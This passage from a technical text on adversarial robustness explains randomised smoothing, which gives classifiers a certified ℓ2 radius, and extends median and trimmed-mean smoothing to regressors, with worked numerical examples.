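| TRADES with an extreme weight on smoothness | Nothing, since the network labelled every image "ship" |

They conclude that a well-oriented boundary and a smooth score are together sufficient for recognisable perturbations. The results for the "ship" network suggest that smoothness isn't enough without a useful boundary, and those for the ordinary network suggest that fitting the labels isn't enough without smoothness. But each result comes from a single network judged by eye, and the experiment doesn't prove that both properties are necessary. Recognisability also didn't follow robustness exactly, since TRADES with its usual weight was the most robust method but its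 images were harder to recognise than those from PGD training.

### Randomised smoothing for classifiers

Randomised smoothing changes how the classifier is used and, unlike the methods so far, guarantees that an attack will fail. Given any classifier g, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of x, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, applies g to the noisy copies, and returns the most common label.

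Let p be the probability that g gives a noisy copy of x the winning label, and suppose p is above ½. An attacker who shifts x by r also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The probability p falls most when all the inputs with the winning label are on the side that the cloud is leaving. In this case, g gives the winning label to every input whose displacement from x in the direction of r is less than some value c, and another label to the rest.

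Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The noise in the direction of r has standard deviation σ, so p = Φ(c/σ) and therefore c = σΦ⁻¹(p). After the shift, the probability of the winning label is

Φ((c − ‖r‖₂)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖r‖₂/σ)

This stays above ½ as long as ‖r‖₂ < c. The label is therefore safe from every perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For example, if σ = 0.25 and 90% of noisy copies get the same label, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.32. The guarantee holds for any g, however steep or irregular.

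In practice, p has to be estimated from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies that all agree, the radius rises only to 0.95. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the image, so g makes more mistakes.

The guarantee is for the ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.32 covers changes of up to about 1.5/255 in every coordinate at once, much less than the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

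Smoothing doesn't always move the boundary. If g is a linear classifier and x lies at a distance D from its boundary, then p = Φ(D/σ), so the guaranteed radius is exactly D. The smoothed classifier has the same boundary as g and is no more robust. Smoothing removes small pockets and thin spikes of a wrong label, because few noisy copies fall into them. A broad, nearly flat boundary close to the data stays where it is, and moving it requires training g, usually on noisy images.

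Goodfellow and colleagues trained with uniform noise that had a standard deviation of 0.14 per pixel. If 1,000 copies of an image with Gaussian noise of that size all received the same label, this would guarantee a radius of about 0.36, far less than the length of their attack.

### Smoothing for regressors

A regressor has no class label to keep unchanged, so smoothing can only limit how far its output moves when the input shifts. Averaging the outputs over many noisy copies of the input gives such a limit only if the outputs are bounded. Otherwise, one noisy copy in a million could have an output large enough to dominate the average, and a small shift in the input could make such copies more common.

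Median smoothing returns the median output instead. Its guarantee follows from the classifier argument, applied to the question of whether the output is below some threshold t. If a share p of the noisy copies of x have outputs below t, then after a shift of length at most ε, the share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ). This is at least ½ whenever p is at least Φ(ε/σ), and the median is then no higher than t. The same argument works from below. The new median must therefore lie between two percentiles of the outputs at the original x:

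the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile and the Φ(ε/σ) percentile

Suppose σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.125. Then ε/σ is 0.5, and the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If those percentiles of a steering network's outputs on noisy copies of a camera image are 1.2° and 2.6°, no perturbation of size at most ε can push the smoothed angle outside that range. For ε = 0.5, the limits would be the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which could be much further apart.

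The range between the two percentiles is narrow only if the regressor already changes little over distances of about σ. For a linear regressor with slope L, the percentiles lie Lε below and above the median, which is the same range an attacker could reach without smoothing. In the earlier example f(x) = x₁ + 50x₂, smoothing leaves the excess slope of 50 unchanged. Smoothing does protect against narrow spikes, because with the limits at the 31st and 69th percentiles, a spike that affects fewer than 30% of the noisy copies can't push the range beyond the outputs of the other copies.

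A trimmed mean is a compromise between the average and the median. It discards a fixed share of the lowest and highest outputs and averages the rest. With 10% trimmed at each end and ε/σ equal to 0.5, the guarantee depends on outputs up to about the 96th percentile, so rare enormous values have no effect. Trimming less uses more of the outputs but makes the guaranteed range more sensitive to extreme ones.

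All these ranges describe how stable the output is, and a stable output can still be wrong. If the true quantity changes sharply near x, heavy smoothing blurs the change and increases the error even without an attack. This blurring doesn't affect a smoothed classifier's prediction as long as the right label keeps its majority, but all of it counts toward a regressor's error.
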